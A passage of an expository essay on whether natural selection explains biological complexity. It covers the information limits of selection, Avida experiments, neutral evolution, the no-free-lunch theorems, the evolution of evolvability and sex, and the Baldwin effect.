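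Watkins found that an asexual population of size N can maintain at most on the order of log N ÷ u bits, where u is the mutation rate per site. For sexual populations the maximum is on the order of 1/u², if genomes are very long and the population is larger than about 1/(4u). With a mutation rate of one in a thousand, a short genome can keep about 700 sites free of errors. A genome of ten million sites would be correct at only about 56% of them, but it could hold about 113,000 bits. Watkins compares such genomes to error-correcting codes, which spread a message over many unreliable symbols. His model exaggerates genetic mixing, because a child can inherit each site from a different member of the parent population. However, he found the same broad contrast in simulations with two parents.

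These results come from particular models, and nobody has yet proved a general limit on how much information selection can maintain at a given cost. In *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, Krakauer (2011) argues for a different kind of limit, that organisms cannot become more complex than the environment that selects them, however long selection continues. He also argues that the physics of repairing errors limits how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome.

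### The 25-megabyte genome

Yudkowsky wrote his 2007 essay to answer the suggestion that natural selection's cumulative power must exceed human intelligence because it has had billions of years to work. He assumed that selection in mammals supplies roughly one bit per generation, and that DNA copying makes about 10⁻⁸ errors per base per generation. He also used the biologists' rule "one mutation, one death". A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while a mild one spreads to many carriers before it causes a death, so each harmful mutation causes one death on average. He inferred that one bit of selection could protect at most 10⁸ bases. At two bits per base, everything meaningful in human DNA would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

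The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the argument confused two kinds of information. Selection may choose only a few bits directly, but copying and rearrangement can turn them into a much longer stretch of working DNA. Yudkowsky accepted this objection to the speed limit, because many useful bases appear at once if a gene is duplicated and the copy takes on a new job. But he replied that each of those bases still needs protection from copying errors, so the limit on the total would stand.

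His own simulation then contradicted the limit on the total. The mistake was to read "one mutation, one death" to mean that each death could remove only one mutation. That is true of lethal mutations, but milder ones accumulate, and recombination gives some individuals many more of them than others. If the average individual carries 10,000 mild mutations, scattered at random, the less fit half carry about 80 more than average, so removing that half lowers the average by about 80.

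The same reasoning gives the size of genome that selection can protect. In a genome of G sites, mutation adds errors in proportion to G times the mutation rate, while selection removes them in proportion to √G. These rates balance when G is on the order of 1 divided by the square of the mutation rate. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found this inverse-square relationship in simulations of 1,000 individuals with 1,000 sites each. At a mutation rate of 0.005, Yudkowsky's rule would have allowed 200 good sites, but the population kept about 947. When another reader removed sexual reproduction from the program, the relationship disappeared and the population kept only about a third as much information.

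Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay advising readers not to cite his calculation. He still thought evolution probably has some limit on complexity, because species do not appear to gain thousands of bits per generation and the human genome contains fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes. Neither observation gives a figure in megabytes, since a gene count leaves out the DNA that controls when and where genes are active. The simulation doesn't show that the human genome holds more than 25 megabytes of meaningful information either, because it assumed random mating, independent sites and perfect removal of the less fit half. But Yudkowsky had also argued in the discussion that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit into 25 megabytes, and that upper limit has no support without the calculation.

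## Whether selection explains the growth of complexity

A limit on how much information selection can maintain does not show that selection produced the complexity that organisms have. "The growth of complexity" also covers three different facts, which may have different causes:

1. Some organisms are complex. A mammal has a great many kinds of cell, while most bacteria live as single cells.
2. The maximum has risen. For most of the history of life, no organism was as intricate as an insect.
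3. Complex parts work well. The lens, iris and retina of an eye together form an image.

Random change could in principle account for the first two, because things that vary tend to spread out, which makes their extremes more extreme, but it cannot plausibly account for the third. Like the jumbled car, nearly all intricate arrangements of parts do nothing useful, so something has to pick out those that work. Selection can do this, but it does not always favour complexity, as shown by cave fish that have lost their eyes and tapeworms that have lost their guts.

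### The hardest function in Avida

Most intermediate forms of real organs are extinct, and few left fossils. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues therefore studied self-copying computer programs in a system called Avida, where they could trace every ancestor. Each population held 3,600 programs, which began as identical strings of 50 instructions and sometimes made errors when copying themselves. Programs competed for processing time, and got more of it if they performed logic functions on 32-bit strings.

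The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which gives 1 wherever the two inputs agree. EQU requires at least five NAND operations, along with other instructions that move the data. Performing one of the simplest functions doubled the processing time a program received, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

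| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed because nothing preserved partial success, as with the 40-digit target that is rewarded only when complete. They failed despite testing more genotypes on average (21.5 million) than the populations rewarded for all nine functions (12.2 million). No particular simpler function was essential, though, since each of the eight was missing from at least one of the 23 programs whose offspring first performed EQU.

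In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the function EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. The program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. But 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. A function can therefore evolve in small steps even if losing any one of dozens of parts would now destroy it.

Of the 111 changes on the route to EQU, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change just before the one that produced EQU disabled the program's NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. Reversing that change after EQU had appeared made EQU disappear.

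Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediates. They replied, fairly, that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that EQU never evolved without them. But because the researchers chose the rewards, the experiment shows what selection can do with a series of useful steps, not how often such a series occurs in nature.

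### Complexity without an advantage

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the maximum complexity of life could rise without any tendency for lineages to become more complex. Life began close to the least complexity a living thing can have, so lineages that changed at random could only spread upwards.

In a simple version of this model, each lineage's complexity goes up or down by one unit at random at each step, but cannot fall below zero. After 10,000 steps, the average complexity is about 80. The most complex of 100 independent lineages typically reaches about 270, and the most complex of a million about 500. Yet the most common values are still near zero, much as bacteria are still the most common organisms.

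Starting near a lower bound on complexity could have caused the maximum to rise, but that doesn't show that it did. A useful test is whether lineages that start far above the bound also tend to become more complex, since the bound has little effect on them. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* asks whether the trend is an artefact of starting near the bound, and uses Avida to look for an alternative explanation. It found that populations evolving in response to one another developed more complex traits, so selection can also raise the maximum, at least in Avida.

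In *Biology's First Law* (2010), the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon predict that complexity tends to rise even without a lower limit on it. They measure complexity by how many kinds of part an organism has, or how much its parts differ. Parts that start out alike undergo different accidental changes, as the pickets of a new fence weather differently, so they tend to diverge unless selection or some constraint prevents it. Their measure deliberately ignores function, so a machine whose identical gears have rusted in different ways has become more complex, even if it no longer works.

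In a small population, chance can overwhelm weak selection, and the population geneticist Michael Lynch argues that many complications of animal and plant genomes built up this way. By the standard formula for a sexual species, a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in a million spreads to every member of an effective population of 10,000 about 98% as often as a mutation with no effect. In an effective population of ten million, it almost never does. One of the complications Lynch has in mind is the intron, a stretch of DNA that interrupts a gene and that the cell has to cut out of the RNA copy. Bacteria, which have much larger populations, have more compact genomes. Some of the extra DNA later became useful, but selection is still needed to explain how it came to work well.

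Constructive neutral evolution, a fourth mechanism, can make a part indispensable without making anything work better. Suppose a protein has two surfaces that bind to different neighbours, and an accident duplicates its gene. Either copy can now lose one surface harmlessly, because the other copy still has it. If the copies lose different surfaces, the cell needs both copies, and selection will eliminate any mutant that lacks either. The process is hard to reverse because random mutations damage a working surface far more often than they restore a lost one.

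### A resurrected protein ring

In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues tested this explanation on a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. The pump includes a ring of related proteins, which has three kinds of protein in fungi but had two in their ancestors. The researchers inferred the ancestral proteins' sequences from those of their modern descendants, made the proteins in living yeast and checked whether the pump worked.

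One ancestral protein could fill the positions that two specialised proteins, Vma3 and Vma11, now occupy. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* explains that each had lost a different binding surface, and that a single mutation was enough to reproduce each loss. The study also found at least eight other duplications that resemble this one in fungi, so the change may not be a rare accident.

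*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, a review, calls the reconstruction of ancestral proteins the gold standard for testing such explanations. It notes that the third protein gave the pump no new function, and concludes only that the added complexity could plausibly be neutral. A laboratory experiment on yeast cannot rule out that the protein gave a small benefit in the wild hundreds of millions of years ago.

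The review contrasts the ring with haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. When haemoglobin's ancestors first joined in pairs, the change may have been neutral. But when the pairs joined into groups of four, the protein immediately gained useful properties, including cooperativity, in which binding one oxygen molecule makes binding the next easier. Biologists therefore have to test each increase in complexity separately.

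More recent work has applied the method to other proteins. *Molecular time travel* (Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology, 2020) reports a study which found that simple mechanisms other than a benefit to the organism can preserve protein complexes. *Ancestral Chaperonins Provide the First Structural Glimpse into Early Multimeric Protein Evolution* describes resurrected ancestral chaperonins, ring-shaped machines that help other proteins fold. One ancestor formed a mixture of single and double rings, an intermediate state that nobody had observed before, but this does not show whether the second ring was an advantage when it first appeared.

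Selection can also produce complexity as a side effect. *Adaptive ratchets and the evolution of molecular complexity* (2021) models molecules that become more complex because they have to keep working while their environment changes. A part that adds no function today may therefore have evolved through selection rather than neutrally.

Selection is still needed, alongside these mechanisms, to explain working parts. Joseph Thornton, who helped to lead the study of the ring, told the University of Chicago in *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity* that tinkering, degradation and luck had put such molecules together, but they lasted because they helped our ancestors to survive. Although the neutral account explains why fungi need a third protein, it doesn't explain why the ring pumps protons.

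### The no-free-lunch objection

One mathematical objection applies even to the claim that selection explains working parts. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems, when each method tests the same number of different candidates. A problem here assigns a value, such as fitness, to every candidate in a finite search space.

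Häggström gives a short proof of the no-free-lunch (NFL) theorems in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007). Counting every possible problem equally amounts to drawing each candidate's value at random, independently of the others. The values already found then provide no information about the rest, so no rule for choosing the next candidate can help. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck laid face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

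William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem to argue that Darwinian evolution could not produce complex organisms unless somebody had fitted the search to the problem. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, conclude that a search can beat chance on average only by using information about the target or the structure of the search space. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, then ask what it costs to find a search with that information. If blind search succeeds with probability p and a better search with probability q, they measure the improvement as:

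active information = log₂(q/p)

In their example, the target is one of 16 squares, so blind search has a 1 in 16 chance of finding it. A search confined to four squares that include the target has a 1 in 4 chance, so its active information is 2 bits. But somebody has to choose that search from all the possible ones. A later version of the argument, by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks, defines a search by the probability it gives to each outcome. Averaged over all such searches, the chance of success is only p, the same as for blind search. At most a fraction p/q of them can therefore succeed with probability q or better, since otherwise the average would exceed p. Finding one of these good searches at random requires at least log₂(q/p) bits, which is the active information of a search that succeeds with probability q.

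Finding a good search can take much more information. If every way of dividing probability among the 16 squares is equally likely, only about 1.3% of searches have at least a 1 in 4 chance of success. Finding one of these takes about 6.2 bits and saves 2 bits.

### Why fitness landscapes are searchable

The theorems are correct, and critics of intelligent design generally accept them. *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) explains that the dispute is over what follows from them. Häggström replies that real fitness landscapes, which assign a fitness to each genotype, are nothing like random ones. In a random landscape, changing one base of a healthy person's DNA would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with a random sequence, and given the human mutation rate, nobody would be alive. In reality, similar genomes usually have similar fitness, which Häggström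 calls clustering. Clustering allows selection to work because a slightly better genotype is likely to have even better ones nearby.

In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) object that Dembski and his colleagues average over a collection of searches, most of which don't use fitness and some of which move towards lower fitness. They compare these searches with a simple organism that has 1,000 bases of DNA. It checks all 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one base, and moves to the fittest if that is an improvement. After one step, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw to have found the best sequence. Even when fitness is assigned to sequences at random, it usually ends up fitter than 99.98% of all sequences.

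This shows that a process can have a lot of active information just because it responds to fitness, even if no one designed the landscape. But it does not show that climbing beats blind search on a random landscape. The organism examined 3,001 sequences in its first step, and a blind search that tried 3,001 different sequences and kept the best would have the same chance. The advantage of climbing comes from clustering, so Häggström's reply is the stronger of the two.

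Felsenstein and English also explain where clustering comes from. Under ordinary physics, most things interact strongly with only a few others, so the effects of most mutations do not depend on every other base in the genome. Two harmful changes together are usually worse than one, and two helpful changes are usually better. A defender of Dembski's position, quoted in *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), granted that physics makes landscapes somewhat smoother than chance, but doubted that this was enough to account for biology, though he admitted that he had no proof. So the disagreement is about how smooth real landscapes are, which biologists have to settle by measurement.

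A more general explanation would be that the world follows simple laws. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, tested whether simplicity is enough. They used a Solomonoff prior, which gives problems that a short program can generate far more weight than random ones, instead of weighting all problems equally. Under this prior, some methods do outperform others.

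But the advantage is limited, because the expected number of trials needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the size of the search space with any method. This is because some simple problems are very hard. Suppose one of a million candidates scores 1 and the rest score 0. The problem is simple, since about 20 bits are enough to specify the best candidate, but without information about which candidate it is, any method needs about 500,000 trials on average to find it.

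Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating this limit, because the constant of proportionality may be tiny. For a method that takes 100 bits to describe, their general argument guarantees only a fraction on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the search space. Their measure also counts only the discovery of the best candidate, whereas evolution needs only genotypes good enough to survive. Still, they show that simple laws alone do not guarantee a searchable world, because the laws must also make partial success informative.

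Nobody has explained why the world has laws of that kind. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, whom Häggström quotes, asked where the landscapes that suit Darwinian evolution came from. Jeavons, a computer scientist, argues from experience that evolutionary algorithms generally need considerable fine-tuning. Häggström thinks clustering needs no special explanation, since similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature. That is a good reason to expect clustering in biology, but it assumes the same regularity in the rest of nature without explaining it. Felsenstein and English leave the question to cosmologists. The theorems show that successful search depends on structure in the world, but they do not explain that structure or show that a designer put it there.

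### Proposed general laws

Two recent theories try to describe the growth of complexity in both living and non-living systems. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, by Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues (2023), proposes a law of increasing functional information, the measure based on how rare a working configuration is. Under this law, a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. "Function" here includes lasting, as a stable mineral does, as well as keeping a process going and generating new configurations. The law therefore covers stars and minerals as well as organisms.

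The law fits laboratory searches such as the one that found the ribozyme QT45 in 2026, where researchers chose the function and knew roughly how many candidates they had tested. It is hard to test elsewhere. In Avida, programs varied and competed in 50 populations where only the function EQU earned a reward, yet none of the populations acquired it. A defender of the law could reply that selection for EQU never began because no program performed it. But then the law comes close to the claim that functional information increases once selection begins, and it doesn't predict when that will happen or how far the increase will go.

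Treating persistence as a function also blurs the difference between sorting and cumulative search, since durable minerals and long-lived stars do not usually pass on their durability. The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein objected in 2024 that increasing information and complexity do not drive evolution. The fungal ring suggests a related problem, since it gained a part without gaining any known function, and a law about functional information does not explain complexity of that kind.

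Assembly theory, developed by the chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues, leaves function out. It gives each object an assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts when every piece already made can be used again. A string of 16 As has an index of 4, because each step can double the length. A string of 16 different letters has an index of 15. The theory then combines the index with the number of copies:

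A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1)/N, summed over all kinds of object i

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of each kind of object, nᵢ its number of copies and N the total number of objects. An object with only one copy contributes nothing, however intricate it is, because it might have formed by chance. Many copies of an intricate object suggest that some process makes it repeatedly. In 2021 Cronin's group reported that, among the samples they tested, only those produced by life contained molecules with an index above about 15.

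Hazen and colleagues challenged that threshold in 2024 by calculating higher indices for some molecular clusters found in minerals. In the same year, Hector Zenil and colleagues argued that the index is a form of data compression already familiar to computer scientists, and that it does not explain selection. Christopher Kempes, Walker, Cronin and colleagues replied in a 2025 paper with examples in which the index differs from standard compression measures, but these examples do not show that the index explains how selection works.

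Even if the index proves a reliable sign of life, it would not explain why complex parts work well. A cell can make as many copies of a useless protein as of a useful one, and if both have the same index, they contribute equally to A. The fungal ring's third protein would also count towards A, whether or not it ever helped a fungus.

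## How evolution changes its own search: sex, evolvability and learning

Selection requires a series of steps that each bring some benefit. How fast it finds them depends partly on the organisms' genes, which influence how often copying errors occur and whether offspring combine genes from two parents. Evolution can therefore change its own search. Yudkowsky's third claim is that the large accelerations in history came from changes of this kind. Testing it requires a way to distinguish these changes from ordinary adaptations.

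### Sorting the great innovations

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky compares natural selection to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs without being rewritten by them. The cycle of mutation and selection is a protected meta level because the organisms it produces normally leave it unchanged. His exceptions are sex, cells and DNA. He thinks any good programmer would come up with such ideas in ten minutes, yet biologists organise the whole history of life around them.

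*Life's Story Continues*, an essay from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, divides the speed of evolution into three factors. The first is the slope, meaning how many better designs lie close to the present one and how much better they are. The others are the resources of the search, such as population size, and how efficiently the search uses them. Object-level adaptations can change the slope and the resources. If a species evolves to digest grass better, for example, its population can grow, and a larger population produces more mutations.

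Yudkowsky guessed that extra trials help less and less. If the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, the best of 10,000 such mutations is about 9.8 times as good as the average one, and the best of ten million is about 16.7 times as good. A thousandfold increase in trials therefore improves the best result by only about 70%.

The table shows how he sorted four major innovations.

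| Innovation | New designs within reach | Change in the search itself | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Chemicals with specialised jobs | Genes in one cell survive or die together | A matter of taste |
| DNA | Working molecules that need not also store the pattern | More accurate copying, so selection can maintain more information | Meta level |
| Sex | New combinations of existing genes | Recombination | The clearest meta-level case |
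| Many-celled animals | Bodies of specialised cells with the same genes | None to speak of | Object level |

Cells are a borderline case. They leave the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection almost unchanged, but Yudkowsky thought that anyone who counts sex as a change in the search should count cells too. DNA led him to wonder whether any innovation that opens up so many new designs should count, and he joked that his categories were already breaking down.

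Yudkowsky dismissed the first single-celled eukaryotes, the nucleated cells from which animals, plants and fungi descend. A reader replied that mitochondria had given these cells enough energy to support much larger genomes. If so, an innovation he had dismissed greatly widened the search. His categories are therefore a poor guide to how important an innovation was, and he accepted that object-level innovations could be enormous. He also accepted that evolution could accelerate exponentially without any change in the search, if each improvement made others easier to find, so an acceleration in the fossil record is not enough to show that the search changed.

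### Benefits that come too late

Selection has no foresight, so it cannot favour a gene for speeding up adaptation later. This is the main difficulty for any account of how evolution improves its own search. Yudkowsky estimated that an improvement to the search itself must also help its carriers within about two generations, or it will die out. He therefore rejected "it speeds up evolution" as an explanation of sex.

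A mutation that improves evolvability can spread because of an immediate advantage, with evolvability as a by-product. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) uses Wagner's concept of an evolvability-enhancing mutation, one that makes later mutations elsewhere in the genome more beneficial or less harmful on average. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then began selecting for a new colour. The strong selection had favoured proteins that folded more reliably. These proteins also tolerated mutations better and evolved the new colour faster.

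Genes that raise the mutation rate can spread by a different route. In bacteria that reproduce without sex, such a gene stays in the same genome as the mutations it causes, so it spreads with any that are very beneficial. This route is much less effective in a sexual species, because recombination soon separates the gene from the beneficial mutation. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* notes that such genes may spread either with the mutations they cause or because selection favours them directly.

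A high mutation rate still has a drawback, since most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. In Lenski's long-term evolution experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, one population acquired a very high mutation rate and later lost part of the increase. The experiment's website, The LTEE, explains why the rate may fall in stages. A mutant that halves the rate avoids half the harm but still produces 50 times as many beneficial mutations as one that returns to the ancestral rate.

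Mutation rates thus evolve readily, and the meta level is less protected than Yudkowsky's comparison with an interpreter suggests. But unlike sex, which changed how evolution searches, these mutants changed only the speed of the search.

The remaining possibility is selection among lineages. If conditions keep changing, lineages that adapt slowly may go extinct and leave room for lineages that adapt quickly. Lewontin's conditions also apply to lineages, provided that descendants inherit the ability to adapt. But individuals reproduce much faster than lineages replace one another, so a gene that harms its lineage in the long run can take over before the harm appears.

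### Competing explanations of sex

Sex is the hardest case to explain because its disadvantage is immediate. *Is facultative sex the best of both worlds* explains that most of this disadvantage comes from producing males, which do not turn resources into offspring efficiently. Suppose each sexual female leaves one daughter and one son, while an asexual mutant leaves two daughters. The ratio of asexual to sexual females then doubles every generation, so after 20 generations a single mutant among a million females would have about as many female descendants as all the others combined. Yet according to *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, fewer than 1% of animal species are entirely asexual.

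Selection among lineages could explain part of this pattern. Recombination lets a population gain and keep more genetic information, so asexual species may adapt too slowly to last. But this explanation works only if asexual mutants rarely arise or have an early handicap, because otherwise they would take over their species within a few dozen generations. It also doesn't explain why sex persists in species that can reproduce either way, where females that reproduce only asexually should outcompete the others. Biologists have therefore looked for benefits of sex that appear sooner.

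One candidate explanation for sex is defence against parasites. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, parasites adapt to infect the most common types of host, which gives rare types an advantage. A mother who mixes her genes with a mate's has varied offspring, including some rare types. Field and laboratory studies support the idea, but *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* concludes that only highly virulent parasites can maintain mating between individuals in this way. The hypothesis also requires particular parasites to infect particular hosts, and *Temperature alters specificity in a host-parasite interaction* (2026) warns that changes in the environment may disrupt this matching.

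Another explanation is selective interference. When a beneficial mutation arises in a genome full of harmful ones, selection in an asexual lineage can act only on the genome as a whole. Recombination can move the beneficial mutation into a genome with fewer harmful ones, and a gene that promotes recombination may be inherited with the improved combination for a while. The benefit can therefore begin within a few generations. *The Tree of Sex consortium* (2025) reports that recent theory favours interference as the main driver of sex with recombination, but that the evidence covers only individual genes and a limited range of species.

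In *The Origin and the Adaptive Function of Genetic Recombination in Sexual Reproduction*, Bernstein and Bernstein (2026) emphasise repair instead. They cite experiments on viruses that infect bacteria and on the single-celled *Paramecium*, in which recombination during sexual reproduction overcame damage that would otherwise have been harmful or lethal. This benefit is as immediate as the disadvantage of sex. However, a cell with two copies of each chromosome can use one to repair the other without finding a mate, so repair explains recombination better than it explains mating.

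More than one of these explanations may be right. Under all of them except selection among lineages, sex could have changed evolution's search but spread for other reasons. The change would then be a lucky side effect, which is still compatible with Yudkowsky's history.

### Selecting bacteria for evolvability

Barnett, Meister and Rainey tested selection among lineages directly in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has one form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of its broth, and another that makes no cellulose. Each lineage repeatedly had to switch from the first form to the second within six days, then back within three. The researchers started every round from a single colony of the form just reached, so a lineage could switch only through a new mutation.

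The researchers used four populations of eight lineages. When a lineage failed to produce the required form, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, so lineages could die and reproduce as cells do.

In one population, the winning lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated about 10,000 times as often as before, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome did not rise. The stretch consists of seven bases near the start of a regulatory gene. Cells read genes in groups of three bases, so an extra copy of the seven bases shifts the groups that follow and disables the gene, and the cell then makes cellulose. Losing the extra copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, because 21 extra bases form complete groups of three. Repeated sequences make the copying machinery slip, so each extra copy makes further changes more likely.

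The history of this switch shows how immediate benefits can lead to evolvability. Over successive rounds, some mutations damaged the regulatory gene and others compensated by making the cell read it more often, until its activity had risen thirtyfold. Heavy use makes a gene more prone to errors, and by then mutations that shift how it is read were three times as common, even before any extra copy appeared. One extra copy raised the rate a further 150-fold, and five extra copies took it past 10,000 times the ancestral rate. Each mutation survived because it produced the form the bacteria needed then. But some also made their lineages better able to switch again, and selection among lineages favoured those. Once changes in the number of copies had become common, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

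Barnett and colleagues then made the test stricter. They started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and required a switch every day. All the lineages that made the first switch by losing their extra copy failed the next one. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

Switching early probably also gave the bacteria time to adapt in other ways. Of the switches that involved the repeated sequence, 21% came with an additional mutation elsewhere, compared with 6% of the others, and some of these additional mutations were beneficial in their own right.

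*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* takes the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. That is fair for the experiment's conditions, but the special site evolved in only one of the four populations. Two others lost DNA repair genes and mutated 300 to 350 times as often throughout the genome, and the fourth died out. Barnett and colleagues call the regime contrived because they strictly enforced selection among lineages. They think disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions when they must keep evading an immune system, and many such bacteria have repeated sequences that work in the same way as the special site.

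### Changing environments in simulations

Computer experiments can test more conditions. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) used Avida, the system of self-copying programs. They alternated between two environments, each rewarding tasks that the other penalised. After about 30,000 generations, they made every possible change of one or two instructions to the most common program, producing more than three million variants, and counted those perfectly suited to the other environment.

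| Environment | Median number of suitable variants |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 or fewer |
| Random changes about every 30 generations | 16 |
| Regular alternation about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Regular alternation about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

Programs in the last group had evolved to be close to the boundary between two ways of living. The researchers also let mutation rates evolve. When populations started at one error per thousand instructions copied, those whose environment alternated every 30 generations ended with a mutation rate over 100 times that of populations in a constant environment.

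These are two different kinds of evolvability. Having many suitable variants nearby helped populations readapt to an environment they had met before, but did not help them with 127 new tasks. A higher mutation rate did help with those tasks, which Kumawat and colleagues confirmed by giving the evolved rates to other programs. Their programs could not reproduce sexually or sense the environment, so they could respond to it only through mutation.

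They also used only one pair of environments. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) simulated 105 pairs in *The variability of evolvability*, with each environment requiring gene networks to grow a particular target pattern. Alternating between two targets raised average fitness and made organisms more tolerant of mutations, but its effect on the highest fitness reached depended on the pair. In some cases, adapting to one target left a population on a flat part of the other target's fitness landscape, where almost no mutation changed fitness. Some populations stayed within a few mutations of the other pattern, while others evolved to grow either pattern depending on conditions. A changing environment can favour evolvability, but does not reliably do so.

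### The Baldwin effect

An organism that can grow either pattern in response to a cue does part of the search within its own lifetime. Learning moves more of the search there. It can also guide evolution, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) models an organism with 20 possible connections in its brain, each controlled by one gene. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations improves fitness. As with the 40-digit target that gives no benefit until it is complete, there are no intermediate improvements for ordinary selection to favour.

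Each gene in the model has three versions. One sets its connection correctly, one sets it wrongly, and one leaves it open as a switch. An organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches and stops if it finds the right combination. The sooner it succeeds, the more it reproduces. An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed, and has a fitness of 1. For the others, where g is the number of trials used:

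fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1,000)

An organism born with every connection correct has a fitness of 20, and one that uses up its trials without success has a fitness of 1. The table gives the average fitness under these rules for organisms with no wrong genes.

| Open switches | Possible settings | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
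| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Without learning, every row except the last would be close to 1. Learning turns a single spike in fitness into a slope, because each further correct gene halves the number of settings left to try. Selection can then favour organisms with more correct genes. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack while somebody tells you when you are getting close.

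The population has 1,000 organisms, and at the start half of all genes are open, a quarter correct and a quarter wrong. Only about three organisms in the first generation have no wrong gene. A typical one of these has 13 open genes and about one chance in nine of learning the answer, which is enough for selection to begin. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, learning populations found the answer after producing far fewer than a million organisms, and populations without learning never found it.

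The table also shows why genes do not completely replace learning. Closing the last five switches raises fitness by only about 3%, because organisms learn them quickly. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, therefore argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours learning, since a learned behaviour becomes innate only if the open genes disappear too. They ran the model until every organism was genetically identical. The fully correct genotype took over in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. By extrapolating from easier cases, they estimated that its chance without learning was about one in ten million.

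So learning does help in the model, but most runs still failed, and the size of the advantage depends on the starting point. If half the genes start out correct and almost none are open, learning lowers the chance of success. Making learning too easy also lowers that chance, and with 20 genes a limit of about 256 trials would have worked better than 1,000. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, similarly found that networks that learned to recognise patterns evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning.

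It is less clear how much the effect matters in nature. Hinton and Nowlan say biologists have little reason to care about it if they believe fitness landscapes already have slopes that evolution can climb. Fontanari and Santos think structures that are useless until complete probably don't exist. The same logic may extend beyond learning. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) adapts Hinton and Nowlan's simulation to argue that cooperation can also guide evolution.

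The Baldwin effect complicates Yudkowsky's classification of evolutionary innovations. He wrote that brains grew more sophisticated between the first sexual animals and human beings without changing the nature of evolution. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning leaves mutation and selection unchanged but reshapes the fitness landscape on which they act, much as cells and DNA did.

### When a search produces a searcher

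Natural selection can give an organism a fixed response or the ability to learn a response. *Evolutions Building Evolutions* contrasts a plant that releases a chemical to attract the predators of caterpillars attacking it with a pigeon that pecks around until it hits a lever that gives it food. The plant could hardly discover the right chemical by trial and error in one lifetime. Its response works from the start, but only because many of its ancestors met caterpillars. The pigeon can learn to use a lever that no pigeon has seen before, but it has to make many useless pecks and needs a brain to remember the useful ones.

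The choice depends on how often a stored response would be right. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 units of fitness, and that learning it costs 3, including the upkeep of the brain. A learner then scores 7 in any environment. An organism with a fixed response scores 10 when the response suits the environment and nothing when it doesn't. If it is right in 90% of generations, it averages 9 and does better than the learner. If it is right in half of them, it averages 5 and does worse. In general, learning pays on average when:

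chance that the stored response is wrong × value of the right response > cost of learning

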